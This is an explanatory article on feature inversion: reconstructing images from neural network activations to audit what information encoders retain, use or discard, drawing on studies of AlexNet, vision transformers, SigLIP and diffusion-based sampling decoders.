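# Reconstructing inputs from internal activations to audit what AI models retain

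## What it means to reconstruct an input from activations

Reconstructing an input from activations means using the numbers that a neural network computes partway through its work to produce a picture or text that resembles the original input. For artificial networks, this is usually called feature inversion. Brain decoding is closely related but starts from a recording of someone's brain. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted image classifiers to learn what information a network's output preserves about a picture, and similar questions still motivate much of the work.

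An auditor needs to know how much of a reconstruction comes from the activation and how much from the program that draws it, and working this out is most of the difficulty of the subject. Suppose a company says that its hiring model ignores an applicant's sex, and a reconstruction from the model's activations correctly shows a woman's face. This doesn't prove that the model kept the information, because the program that drew the face was trained on many other faces and may have based this one on what applicants for that job usually look like.

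### Activations, encoders and decoders

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The input is also a list of numbers. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input. Many papers call this "features", a "representation" or a "hidden state". Activations change from one input to the next, even though the weights stay the same.

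The encoder f is the part of the network that leads up to the layer chosen for inspection. It maps an input x to that layer's activation, h = f(x). A decoder is any procedure that maps h back to something like x.

Reconstructing an input from its activation is hard because different inputs can give the same activation. An encoder that received two numbers and passed on only their sum would turn both (3, 4) and (5, 2) into 7, so nobody could tell from the 7 which pair produced it. The preimage of an activation is the set of all inputs that give it, or very nearly give it. Designers often want large preimages, since a classifier should recognise a dog anywhere in the frame. A decoder that must return one picture therefore has to select one member of the preimage, and it does so using a prior, meaning assumptions about inputs that don't depend on the activation. A programmer may write the prior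 by hand, for instance as a rule that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, or the decoder may learn it from the pictures or texts in its training data.

### How the activation and the prior combine

Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two:

p(x|h) ∝ p(h|x) p(x)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability that the input was x given the activation h. On the right, the likelihood p(h|x) is the probability of getting the activation h if the input was x, and the prior p(x) is the probability of x before seeing the activation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible inputs turns it into probabilities that add up to 1.

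In an ordinary trained network chance plays no part, and the same input always gives the same activation. The likelihood is then 1 for every input in the exact preimage and 0 for everything else. So the activation does only one job in the formula, which is to strike out the inputs that could not have produced it. Among the survivors, the posterior odds are simply the prior odds:

p(x₁|h) / p(x₂|h) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

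If a decoder prefers one survivor to another, the preference comes entirely from its prior.

Physical measurements are noisy, so the likelihood falls gradually as the measurement predicted from x moves away from the recorded one. Different inputs can still have the same likelihood. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* (Zhang, Cottaris and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to a simulated human retina and points out that an image can be varied in infinitely many ways without changing the likelihood. The signals from the retina's light receptors cannot distinguish these variations, so the reconstruction has to rely on the prior to choose among them.

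The same formula is common in image restoration and medical imaging, where the priors have become very strong. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026), for example, takes its prior from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A strong prior gives clean, realistic pictures, which can make wrong details hard to notice. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that the measurement anchors a reconstruction, while the prior supplies whatever the measurement constrains weakly or not at all. They distinguish visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot, from details that look plausible but are wrong for the particular case. They detect the second kind by comparing the reconstruction with the true image.

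### The banana example

A decoder can correctly guess a detail from its training data even when the activation doesn't contain it. In an invented example, an encoder keeps the shape of fruit in photographs but not its colour. In the decoder's training data, 95% of bananas are yellow and the other 5% are green. Someone photographs a banana and uses the decoder to reconstruct the photograph from its activation.

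Two candidates remain, a yellow banana and a green one. Both produce the same activation, so both have likelihood 1, and their posteriors equal their priors, 0.95 for yellow and 0.05 for green. A decoder that returns the most probable input will therefore always return the yellow banana. Over 1,000 ordinary bananas, it gets the colour right about 950 times. A reader who saw only this score would conclude that the activation contains the colour, when its only information about colour is what the shape implies.

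The decoder's failure shows up on green bananas, which it always reconstructs as yellow. An encoder that keeps colour gives the yellow candidate a likelihood of 0 when the banana is green, so a decoder that follows the formula returns green, however rare green bananas are. On an ordinary mix of bananas, the decoder scores 95% with the encoder that discards colour and 100% with the one that keeps it, a difference that a slightly noisy experiment could easily miss. On green bananas alone, the scores are 0% and 100%.

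A single green reconstruction would not show that the activation retains colour either. A decoder may sample at random from the posterior instead of taking its peak, in which case it produces a green banana one time in twenty, whatever the colour of the real one. The activation carries information about colour only if green comes out more often when green went in, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Feeding the reconstruction back through the encoder to see whether the original activation returns does not help much. The wrongly yellow banana passes that check because this encoder gives yellow and green bananas the same activation.

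Something similar happens in real networks. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) recoloured a stop sign green, but images reconstructed from the deeper stages of an object detector showed it as red.

### No decoder can add information

The banana example is an instance of a general theorem called the data-processing inequality. Nothing a decoder computes from the activation alone can contain more information about the input than the activation does.

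"Information" has an exact sense here. Let H(x) be the entropy of the input, which measures in bits how uncertain one is about x beforehand, and let H(x|h) be the uncertainty that remains once one knows h. The difference is the mutual information,

I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x|h),

and Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, use it as their measure of how much a layer preserves. If x′ is the reconstruction, the theorem is I(x; x′) ≤ I(x; h).

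A fuller basket of fruit makes the phrase "beyond what shape implies" precise. Suppose half the fruit are bananas, 95% of them yellow, and half are apples, 10% of them yellow. Without any information about a fruit, we are almost maximally unsure whether it is yellow, with an entropy of about 1 bit. Knowing its shape reduces the entropy to about 0.38 bits. The shape-only activation therefore carries about 0.62 bits of information about colour, and using it to guess whether a fruit is yellow raises accuracy from 52.5% to 92.5%. Among bananas alone or apples alone, the activation carries zero bits about colour. Two audits of the same encoder will therefore get opposite results, both correct, if one tests on the mixed basket and the other only on bananas.

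Under the theorem, a decoder can still be right about things that the activation lacks. The banana decoder is right 95% of the time, but it relies on general information about bananas that it had before it received this activation. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, point out that when AI-generated images are offered as scientific evidence, their sharper resolution and greater realism are added after the data are collected, so they cannot add any information about the target.

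They also note that the guarantee holds only as long as the activation (or the recording) is the only route by which information about the target reaches the reconstruction. Leakage can open another route, for example when the test images influence how the experimenters prepare the data, and selection by someone who knows the answer can do the same. If a decoder draws five pictures and the experimenter keeps the one closest to the original, that choice can add up to log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information about the original that didn't come from the activation.

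A poor reconstruction can mean either that the activation lost the detail or that the decoder failed to extract it, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on what a decoder can recover. Comparing layers offers a partial check. Each layer computes its output from the state before it, so the information about the input in the network's whole state cannot grow with depth. If a decoder recovers more from the whole state at a late layer than at an early one, the early layer's decoder missed information that was there.

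### Three ways to invert an encoder

One can search for a matching input by starting from an arbitrary picture or text and adjusting it until the encoder gives an activation close to h. One can also train a decoder, usually a second neural network, on many pairs of activations and inputs to predict the input from the activation. A third option is to run each possible input through the encoder and keep those whose activation equals h.

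Search, trained decoders and exact testing differ in how they use a prior over inputs. A search typically minimises the mismatch between activations plus a penalty on unnatural inputs. The penalty makes the prior explicit, though as Shu (2026) notes in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, the starting point also affects which of the matching inputs the search finds. A trained decoder learns its prior implicitly, which Dosovitskiy and Brox contrast with the hand-designed prior of search in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015). Exact testing needs no prior to decide which candidates fit, but it can't return an input that is missing from the list of candidates, and if several fit, it needs some other way to choose between them.

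When recordings are noisy, an exact match is impossible, so researchers rank candidate inputs by likelihood. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* describes a version of this for brain scans. A model predicts the scan that each image in a large collection would evoke, and the decoder averages the images whose predicted scans best match the recorded one. The collection serves as the prior, so if it contained no green bananas, the average would be unlikely to show one.

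### Translator, latent features and generator

Brain decoding needs an extra step because nobody has the brain's encoder as a program to run. A person looks at pictures while a scanner records their brain activity, most often by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, divide the usual pipeline into three components: a translator, latent features and a generator. The translator, often a plain linear regression, maps the brain recording to the latent features, an intermediate description of the picture. In recent work, these features are typically the activations that an artificial network would compute for the picture. The generator then turns them into an image. Some systems go from scan to image in a single trained network, but Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa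 (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, still find the division useful for locating where such a system goes wrong.

Bayes' rule still applies, but the prior is now on the latent features. *Deep adversarial neural decoding* (2017) finds the latent features z that maximise p(y|z) p(z), where y is the brain recording, and then converts z into a picture. A generator trained on photographs adds its own assumptions about how pictures look. The data-processing inequality applies to the whole chain from picture to brain to scan to latent features to image, and each step can lose information. If the latent features describe a banana only as "a banana on a table", the generator has to fill in the colour even when those features are decoded perfectly from the scan.

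### Retained, used and allowed

If a decoder recovers something from an activation in a fair test, an auditor has learned about one of three things that are easy to confuse.

An activation retains a property if the best possible decoder could determine that property from the activation. The network uses the property if changing it inside the activation, while keeping everything else the same, would change the network's output. Permission depends on rules outside the network, set by a law, a contract or a designer's specification.

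Researchers do not all mean the same thing by retention. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) define what an activation represents as whatever a given readout procedure recovers from it. By that definition, the banana activation represents a yellow banana, and misrepresents the fruit if it was green. The definition suits their interest in illusions and dreams, where no matching object is present. It is too broad for an audit because it counts the decoder's guesses as information in the activation. An auditor needs the stricter sense of retention, which covers only what one can in principle tell from the activation itself.

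An activation can retain a property in this strict sense even if the property has no effect on the output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and changing a fruit from green to yellow raises both by 2. If the next stage computes three times the first number minus three times the second, the output changes by 6 − 6 = 0, even though the colour can be read from the activation. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, analyses trained networks as sums of positive and negative contributions and reports that the contributions of background texture partly cancel on many images. Information can also survive until the last step without affecting the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always answers "class zero", although the score it computes for the other class reveals the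 right answer exactly.

Even a vivid reconstruction of an input does not show that the network uses the recovered information. The same is true of a high score from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one chosen property from activations. Probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network acts on it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that a good score can also mislead about retention, because a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise even when the activations don't contain the information. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the property from the activation and checking whether the predictions change, and its experiments found that a high probe score did not imply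 use.

Conversely, if an activation carries no information about a property, the later layers that depend on that activation cannot use the property. This holds only if the activation also lacks hints, such as other features correlated with the property. In the fruit basket example, a pricing model that receives only shape and charges more for bananas will charge more for yellow fruit on average, even though colour is not an input.

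Whether it matters that a model retains a property it doesn't use depends on the rule. One rule might forbid retaining the property at all, for instance because anyone who obtained the activations could recover it. Another might forbid only decisions that depend on the property, which would allow the model to retain it unused. A third might also forbid decisions based on proxies, such as shape in place of colour. The same property can be legitimate in one model and forbidden in another. For example, a patient's sex may be relevant to a diagnosis, while a hiring model may be required to ignore an applicant's sex. A decoder can't detect this difference, because the two models could have identical activations.

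## Inverting image networks by optimisation and by regression

Two methods from 2014 and 2015 shaped most later work on inverting image networks. Both were tested on AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet has five convolutional layers (CONV1 to CONV5), in which each number depends on one region of the picture, followed by three fully connected layers (FC6 to FC8), in which each number can depend on the whole picture. FC8 holds 1,000 numbers, one score per category. AlexNet was trained only to name the right category, so its layers could discard the colour and position of objects where these don't help with the naming.

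### Searching for an image that matches

The search in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* begins with random noise. At each step, the computer runs the current picture through the network and measures how far the resulting activation is from the target, h. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would shrink the gap, and adjusts all the pixels accordingly. This is gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights during training but here changes the pixels while the weights stay fixed.

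Mahendran and Vedaldi use two penalties to keep the picture natural-looking. The search minimises

‖f(x) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λₐ Σ |xᵢ|⁶ + λᵥ Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

The first term is the gap between the activations, scaled by the size of the target. The second sums the sixth power of every pixel value, measured from the average. This sum is tiny for ordinary values and enormous for extreme ones, so the term reflects only the assumption that pixels stay within a normal range. The third, called total variation, penalises differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, on the assumption that pictures consist of smooth patches. Setting β = 1 left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, so some of the softness in these pictures comes from the penalty, not the network.

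In Bayesian terms, the penalties are a prior under which an image's probability falls exponentially as its penalty grows. This prior contains no information about particular objects, so it favours a smooth banana but not specifically a yellow one.

The weights λₐ and λᵥ set how strongly the prior influences the reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a λᵥ of 0.5 for the earliest layers, 5 for the middle ones and 50 for the last, choosing these values partly by eye to get visually meaningful pictures. Their reconstructions from deep layers therefore depend more on the prior than those from early layers. At FC8, the remaining gap was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. The gap fell to 5.3% with λᵥ at 0.5, but when they lowered the penalty considerably, the results barely resembled natural images. A reconstruction can therefore match the original's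 activations almost perfectly without looking like the original.

### Training a network to return the average

For *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder network for each layer of AlexNet. A trained decoder reconstructs a picture in about 5 milliseconds, while the optimisation search takes 6 seconds.

The search minimises the difference between activations, whereas g is trained to minimise the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction. The best possible decoder under this rule returns the average of all the images that could have produced the activation, weighted by how common they are. Suppose that, given the activation, a pixel has the value xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The expected squared error of a guess g is then Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − g)². Its derivative with respect to g is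 −2 Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − g), which is zero when g = Σ pᵢxᵢ, the weighted average.

Averaging produces blur wherever the images compatible with an activation differ. Suppose an activation shows that a black wall meets a white one but not exactly where, with ten neighbouring columns of pixels equally likely. The average of the ten possible pictures fades from black to white in ten steps instead of having a sharp edge. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much the network discards.

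Blur is only a rough sign of lost information, because a strong prior can hide the loss. In the banana example, suppose yellow is (1, 1, 0) in red, green and blue, and green is (0, 1, 0). If 95% of bananas are yellow, the average is (0.95, 1, 0), which looks like an ordinary yellow banana, with no blur or greyness to show that the colour is a guess.

Dosovitskiy and Brox encountered a real version of this when they also inverted HOG, an older hand-designed description of an image that records the directions of its edges. They computed HOG from greyscale copies of the photographs, so all the colour in their decoder's reconstructions came from the prior. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left some other things grey, such as people, and occasionally chose a wrong colour.

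### Colour and position near AlexNet's output

The two methods gave similar results for AlexNet's convolutional layers. The search recovered nearly exact copies from the first few layers and photographic but increasingly fuzzy pictures from the rest. The trained decoders also lost fine detail gradually across these layers. Their error then roughly doubled between CONV5 and FC6.

The two methods give different results for the fully connected layers. The search produced parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph, and in one case several flamingos at different positions and sizes. Dosovitskiy and Brox noted that the search's pictures from the higher layers completely lost colour and position. Their own decoders produced blurred pictures, but with the right colours and with large objects in roughly the right places, even from the 1,000 scores of FC8.

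A plausible explanation is that colour has only a small effect on these activations. The search can stop at a picture with the wrong colours, because correcting them would hardly improve the match in activations. A decoder trained on many examples can learn which small differences in activations go with which colours. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) later measured how well each method matched both activations and images, and found the same trade-off. The search matched activations well but images badly, and the trained decoder did the reverse.

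The colours recovered from FC8 might have come from the prior, as they did with HOG. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by changing the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue. The reconstructions from FC8 followed the change. This is the green-banana test with a real network, and it shows that the colour came from the scores, although they tried it on only one photograph. Colour also affected the classification, so AlexNet was using it here as well as retaining it.

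When Dosovitskiy and Brox deleted the five highest scores and reconstructed the image from the other 995, the picture changed little, so most of the information, including the colour, lay in the small scores of the lower-ranked categories. In the FC6 layer, they replaced every non-zero value with the same constant, and the reconstruction was almost as good as before. An auditor therefore can't assume that rounding activations or removing their largest values prevents the image from being reconstructed.

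### Inverting vision transformers stage by stage

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each. Training a separate decoder for every layer of such a network takes a lot of computation, because the decoders for late layers have to undo almost the whole network. Rathjens and colleagues instead train small inverse modules, each of which predicts one stage's activation from the next stage's. Running the modules in sequence reconstructs the image. For DETR, a transformer that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them, this reduced the number of trainable weights from 358 million to 96 million.

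They compared DETR with ViT, a classifier. When they recoloured objects, the reconstructions from ViT kept the new colours at every stage, whereas those from DETR drifted back towards the usual ones, as with the green stop sign that came out red. They therefore predicted that odd colours would harm ViT more than DETR, and tested this by running both networks on recoloured images. Only ViT's accuracy fell. This is better evidence than the reconstructions alone, because a decoder's prior cannot affect how the original network performs.

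Other details are harder to attribute. In the reconstructions from DETR's later stages, a horse turned to face the other way and a person wearing a tie acquired a suit. Rathjens and colleagues take this as a sign that DETR has learned which things go together. However, the inverse modules also learned from photographs in which ties tend to come with suits, so they could have added the suit. The pictures do suggest that the actual clothing was difficult to recover at that stage, since the reconstructions from ViT showed no such changes. The cause seems to be largely DETR's first part, a convolutional network that discards much of the detail before the later stages. When Rathjens and colleagues shortened this network, the reconstructions showed colours, shapes and orientations more faithfully.

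### Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP2

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, used trained decoders to study how an encoder's training affects what it retains. They compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match pictures with their captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of its input, and agree with its own outputs (self-distillation). At the smallest picture size, both produce 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture contains, so the size of their output doesn't force them to discard anything.

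For each encoder, a decoder was trained with squared error on 115,000 photographs and tested on another 4,000. Reconstructions were scored by passing each one and its original through a separate network and measuring how similar the two outputs were. The scoring network was either CLIP (another encoder trained on captions) or a large version of SigLIP2. The SigLIP2 encoder gave better reconstructions at all four picture sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels across, with both scoring networks. The largest p-value in any comparison was 0.00022, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

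Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that training on image-based tasks makes an encoder retain more of the picture. That is probable, but a small p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, and SigLIP2 might instead retain the same details as SigLIP in a form that is easier for this particular decoder to use. The training data also differed somewhat, since SigLIP was trained on English captions and SigLIP2 on captions in many languages.

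Their second experiment changed the activations directly. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for a single matrix Q that would turn the activation of each original patch into that of its swapped version. They required Q to be orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and to undo itself when applied twice, because swapping red and blue twice restores the picture. Applying Q to the activations of new photographs and decoding the result gave almost the same pictures as swapping the colours beforehand. The decoder was not trained on Q, so the colours in its output depend on the activation in a regular way and are not just guesses from the shapes.

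A similar experiment shows how such a matrix can contain a hidden prior. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted another matrix to turn the activations of greyscale photographs into those of the colour versions. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours vary little. Since the greyscale activations contained no colour, the matrix must have supplied the usual colours.

Researchers now use trained decoders to study individual components of an activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) strengthens or weakens one component at a time and compares the decoded images to see what that component represents.

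### Recovering images from noisy activations

Onoo and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how much noise can be added to an image's activations before the image becomes unrecoverable. They added random noise to the activations of 64 photographs, then searched for images whose activations matched the noisy ones. They measured the effect of the noise by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations, so it is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for none. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the original activation.

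They count an image as recovered if its pixels are within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original's. The representation size of an image x is then the largest distance at which recovery still works:

r(x) = max { d(h′, f(x)) : d(g(h′), x) < 0.1 }

Here h′ is the noisy activation, g is the search and d is the correlation distance. Representation size measures how far activations can differ and still be inverted to the same input, whereas a preimage is the set of inputs that produce the same activation.

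In VGG19, a convolutional classifier, the average representation size was 0.81 at the first layer and 0.73 at the first layer of the third block. It fell to 0.40 in the fourth block and 0.11 in the fifth. The early values are probably high because the activations describe the picture redundantly, so random errors tend to cancel out. Onoo and colleagues suggest that this may also help explain why pictures can be reconstructed from activations predicted from brain scans, even when those predictions contain considerable error.

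For their image prior, Onoo and colleagues used *Deep Image Prior* (2017), which had already given much clearer inversions of AlexNet than total variation. It uses an untrained convolutional network to turn a fixed random input into a picture, and the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. Even without training, the network's structure favours coherent pictures over pixel noise. The researchers avoided pretrained image generators, which could have added details from the generators' training data.

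Even this prior can remove noise without VGG19. Adding noise directly to photographs and cleaning them up with the prior alone gave a representation size of 0.32. The early and middle layers are far above that, so the prior alone can't explain their robustness. The value of 0.40 in the fourth block is harder to interpret because it varied widely between images.

The prior may also explain why Onoo and colleagues found a representation size of zero at every layer, even the first, for pictures made of random pixels. The prior suppresses fine-grained noise, so the search may be unable to produce such pictures. Onoo and colleagues instead connect the result with how well the network has learned a kind of image.

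### When a weak decoder is to blame

A poor reconstruction may reflect lost information or a weak decoder. For decoders trained with squared error, the two contributions add up exactly:

E‖x − g(h)‖² = E‖x − E[x|h]‖² + E‖E[x|h] − g(h)‖²

The left side is the measured error. The first term on the right is the error of the best possible decoder, which depends only on what the activation retains. The second is the additional error of the decoder used. We can measure only their sum, so a poor decoder applied to an activation that retains a lot can produce the same error, and the same blur, as the best possible decoder applied to one that retains little.

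Rathjens and colleagues inverted the last stage of Swin, another transformer classifier, with both their chain of modules and a single decoder trained end to end. The single decoder had the lower pixel error, 0.018 against 0.029, but Swin correctly classified only 17% of its reconstructions, compared with 46% of the chain's. Swin correctly classifies about 83% of near-perfect copies of the photographs, and it does so from this same last stage, so the activation certainly contained the category. The single decoder had averaged away much of the visible evidence for that category.

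Dosovitskiy and Brox tried to separate the two sources of error by retraining AlexNet together with the decoder, so that its layers would learn to preserve the picture. Reconstructions from CONV5 then became almost perfect, which shows that a decoder of this design can draw detailed pictures from suitable activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the difference between these reconstructions and those from the ordinary AlexNet as an estimate of what the ordinary network's training had discarded. This is probably an overestimate, since retraining also lets the network arrange its information to suit the decoder. A weakness of the retrained networks is that their best reconstructions came from CONV4 rather than CONV1, even though all the information in CONV4 has to pass through CONV1 first.

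Results from larger decoders have since weakened the common belief among researchers that encoders such as DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions or labels, keep the meaning of an image but lose its fine detail. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, left DINOv2 unchanged and trained decoders of several sizes on its activations. Their main score, FID, measures how far the overall statistics of the reconstructions are from those of the real photographs, so lower is better. FID fell from 0.58 with the smallest decoder to 0.49 with the largest, both better than the 0.62 of a widely used encoder built for reconstruction.

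These scores do not show that every detail matches the original. FID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, and part of the training rewarded the decoder for pictures that another network couldn't distinguish from real photographs. A decoder can do well on both by inventing realistic fur or leaves. But the training also penalised differences from the original, which limited how much the decoder could invent.

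Reconstruction quality also depends on which layers are used. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, summed the activations of an encoder's last several layers instead of taking only the final one. This greatly improved reconstructions without changing the encoder. An auditor who had inverted only the final layer could have reported that the network lost details that were still available a few layers earlier.

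With a search, some failures can at least be recognised. The original image has a gap of zero, so a search that ends with a large gap has failed to find a match that exists, and its picture is little evidence of what the activation lacks. When Onoo and colleagues inverted CLIP with their untrained prior, the search was unstable and often returned a picture of a single uniform colour, from early layers as well as late ones.

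## Drawing many images that fit one activation

A single reconstruction shows only one of the images that fit an activation, so it can't show how the others differ. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the decoder of Zheng and colleagues turned a grey Christmas hat red. Even someone who knows the real colour can't tell from this picture whether the activation had lost the grey or the decoder had failed to recover it. If a decoder drew twenty pictures from the same activation and the hats came out in several colours, that would be evidence that the activation had lost the grey.

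Sampling decoders generate many images x from one activation h, aiming to draw each with its posterior probability p(x|h), whereas the decoders in the previous section return one good match or an average. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) proposes that the activation encodes whatever all the samples share and did not retain whatever varies greatly among them. The second part of this rule is more reliable, because a strong prior can make samples agree on something that the activation lacks.

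Agreement among a few samples is also weak evidence because it can arise by chance. With the encoder that discards the colour of bananas, 5% of which are green, a perfect sampler would draw seven yellow bananas in a row about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Bordes and colleagues show seven samples for each activation in their main comparison. An auditor would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one green banana.

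Repeating a search from several random starting points also gives several pictures, but they are not samples from the posterior. How often the search arrives at a certain kind of picture depends on the path it takes and need not reflect how probable that kind is. Shu ran a search from three starting points and got pictures that matched the activation about equally well but only weakly resembled the source photograph.

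### Sampling one pixel at a time

In 2018, Nash and colleagues built a sampling decoder from PixelCNN++, a network that draws an image pixel by pixel, from left to right and top to bottom. The probabilities for each pixel depend on the activation and on the pixels already drawn:

p(x|h) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, h)

This keeps each sample consistent. If the first few pixels of a hat are red, the rest are more likely to be red too. Another sample can start the hat in grey and continue in grey.

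Training minimises the average of −log p(x|h), where x is the true image. This loss strongly discourages the decoder from ruling out any image that could be the true one. For the banana activation, a decoder that draws green with probability q has an expected loss of −0.95 log(1 − q) − 0.05 log q. The loss is smallest at q = 0.05, the true proportion, and infinite at q = 0. Squared-error training is the special case in which the decoder can only describe a single image with independent noise of equal variance added to every pixel.

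The same loss also estimates how much information a layer preserves. Averaged over test images, it equals H(x|h) plus a nonnegative penalty for the decoder's errors. Subtracting the loss from H(x) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(x; h), and a better decoder gives a tighter bound.

Nash and colleagues inverted small classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and tiny colour photographs, training a separate decoder for every layer. Samples from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and those from the second differed only in fine detail. Samples from the fully connected layer varied much more, especially for the photographs, although colours and object structure survived. Yet the estimated information fell most between the two convolutional layers, even though the samples looked almost the same, so the visible variety of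 samples does not reliably show how many bits were lost. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains.

Their clearest demonstration of what samples add used randomly shifted, rotated and stretched digits. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that used global pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature and discards where it occurred. A decoder trained with squared error produced little more than a blur from the pooled network's activations. The sampling decoder drew sharp digits in different places but with the same style and rotation, so the network had lost the digits' position but kept their style and rotation. The difference in information between the two networks was about 6.5 bits, enough to pick out one of about 90 equally likely positions. This figure is only an estimate, because it subtracts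 one lower bound from another.

Nash and colleagues checked the samples by passing them back through the classifier and measuring how far their activations were from the original's. They also measured this distance for the closest training image. At the first layer of the photograph classifier, a sample was about ten times closer than that training image. At the fully connected layer, a sample was farther away than the training image, at 0.74 against 0.53, and the closest of ten samples was still at 0.58. Some of the variety among samples at that layer therefore arose because the decoder didn't match the activation closely, not because the classifier had discarded information.

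### Turning noise into matching photographs

PixelCNN++ worked well only for small images. Bordes and colleagues wanted realistic photographs, so they adapted a diffusion model and called the result RCDM, for representation-conditioned diffusion model. In training, they add random noise ε to a photograph x to get a noisy version xₜ, where t indicates how much noise there is. The network sees xₜ, t and the activation h of the clean photograph, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

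E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, h)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To draw a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

This is a squared error, which produced blurred averages in the previous section. Each prediction here is also an average, but only over the pictures that fit both the activation and the current noisy image. Many pictures fit at the start, so the prediction is vague. As the noise decreases, fewer pictures fit, until those that remain are nearly identical and the result is sharp. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

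Bordes and colleagues used this method mainly to study self-supervised encoders, which learn from photographs without labels. The encoders they chose learn to give similar activations to altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops or recoloured copies. All were versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose main part, the backbone, outputs 2,048 numbers. During training, a smaller network called the projector processes the backbone's output, and the training objective applies to the projector's output. Users normally discard the projector after training because the backbone's activations work better for other tasks.

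Bordes and colleagues tested fidelity by encoding each generated image and ranking 50,000 validation photographs by how close their activations were to those of the generated image. The original photograph's average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised encoders, so it was nearly always the closest. For an encoder trained with category labels, the average was 5.65. They attribute this to the labels, which push all photographs of one category towards similar activations, so a small error can change which one is closest.

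### Backbones, projectors and labels

Samples from the backbones varied little, and even the pose and size of an animal stayed the same. Samples from the projectors varied much more, mostly preserving the general subject but not its surroundings. This contradicted a common belief that self-supervised backbones ignore the alterations used in training. Most of the invariance seems to arise in the projector, which also helps explain why a simple classifier trained on the backbone's activations was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the projector's. Barlow Twins, one of the self-supervised methods, was a partial exception. Samples from its projector, which outputs 8,192 numbers, differed much less from those of its backbone.

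Bordes and colleagues also tested how the samples responded to changes in the input photograph. When they zoomed in or out, or removed or changed the colour, samples from the self-supervised backbones changed accordingly. Shifting the photograph vertically had no visible effect. A change in the samples that matches a change in the input is stronger evidence that the activation retains a property than agreement among samples from one photograph, because the decoder's prior stays the same when the input changes.

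The encoder trained with labels also preserved scale and overall colours, but its samples varied much more in background content and object style. It was also more sensitive to adversarial changes. Bordes and colleagues made almost invisible changes to a photograph of a dog, designed to make a classifier label it a lion. Samples from the encoder trained with labels then showed a lion, while those from the self-supervised encoders kept showing dogs until the changes became visible to a person.

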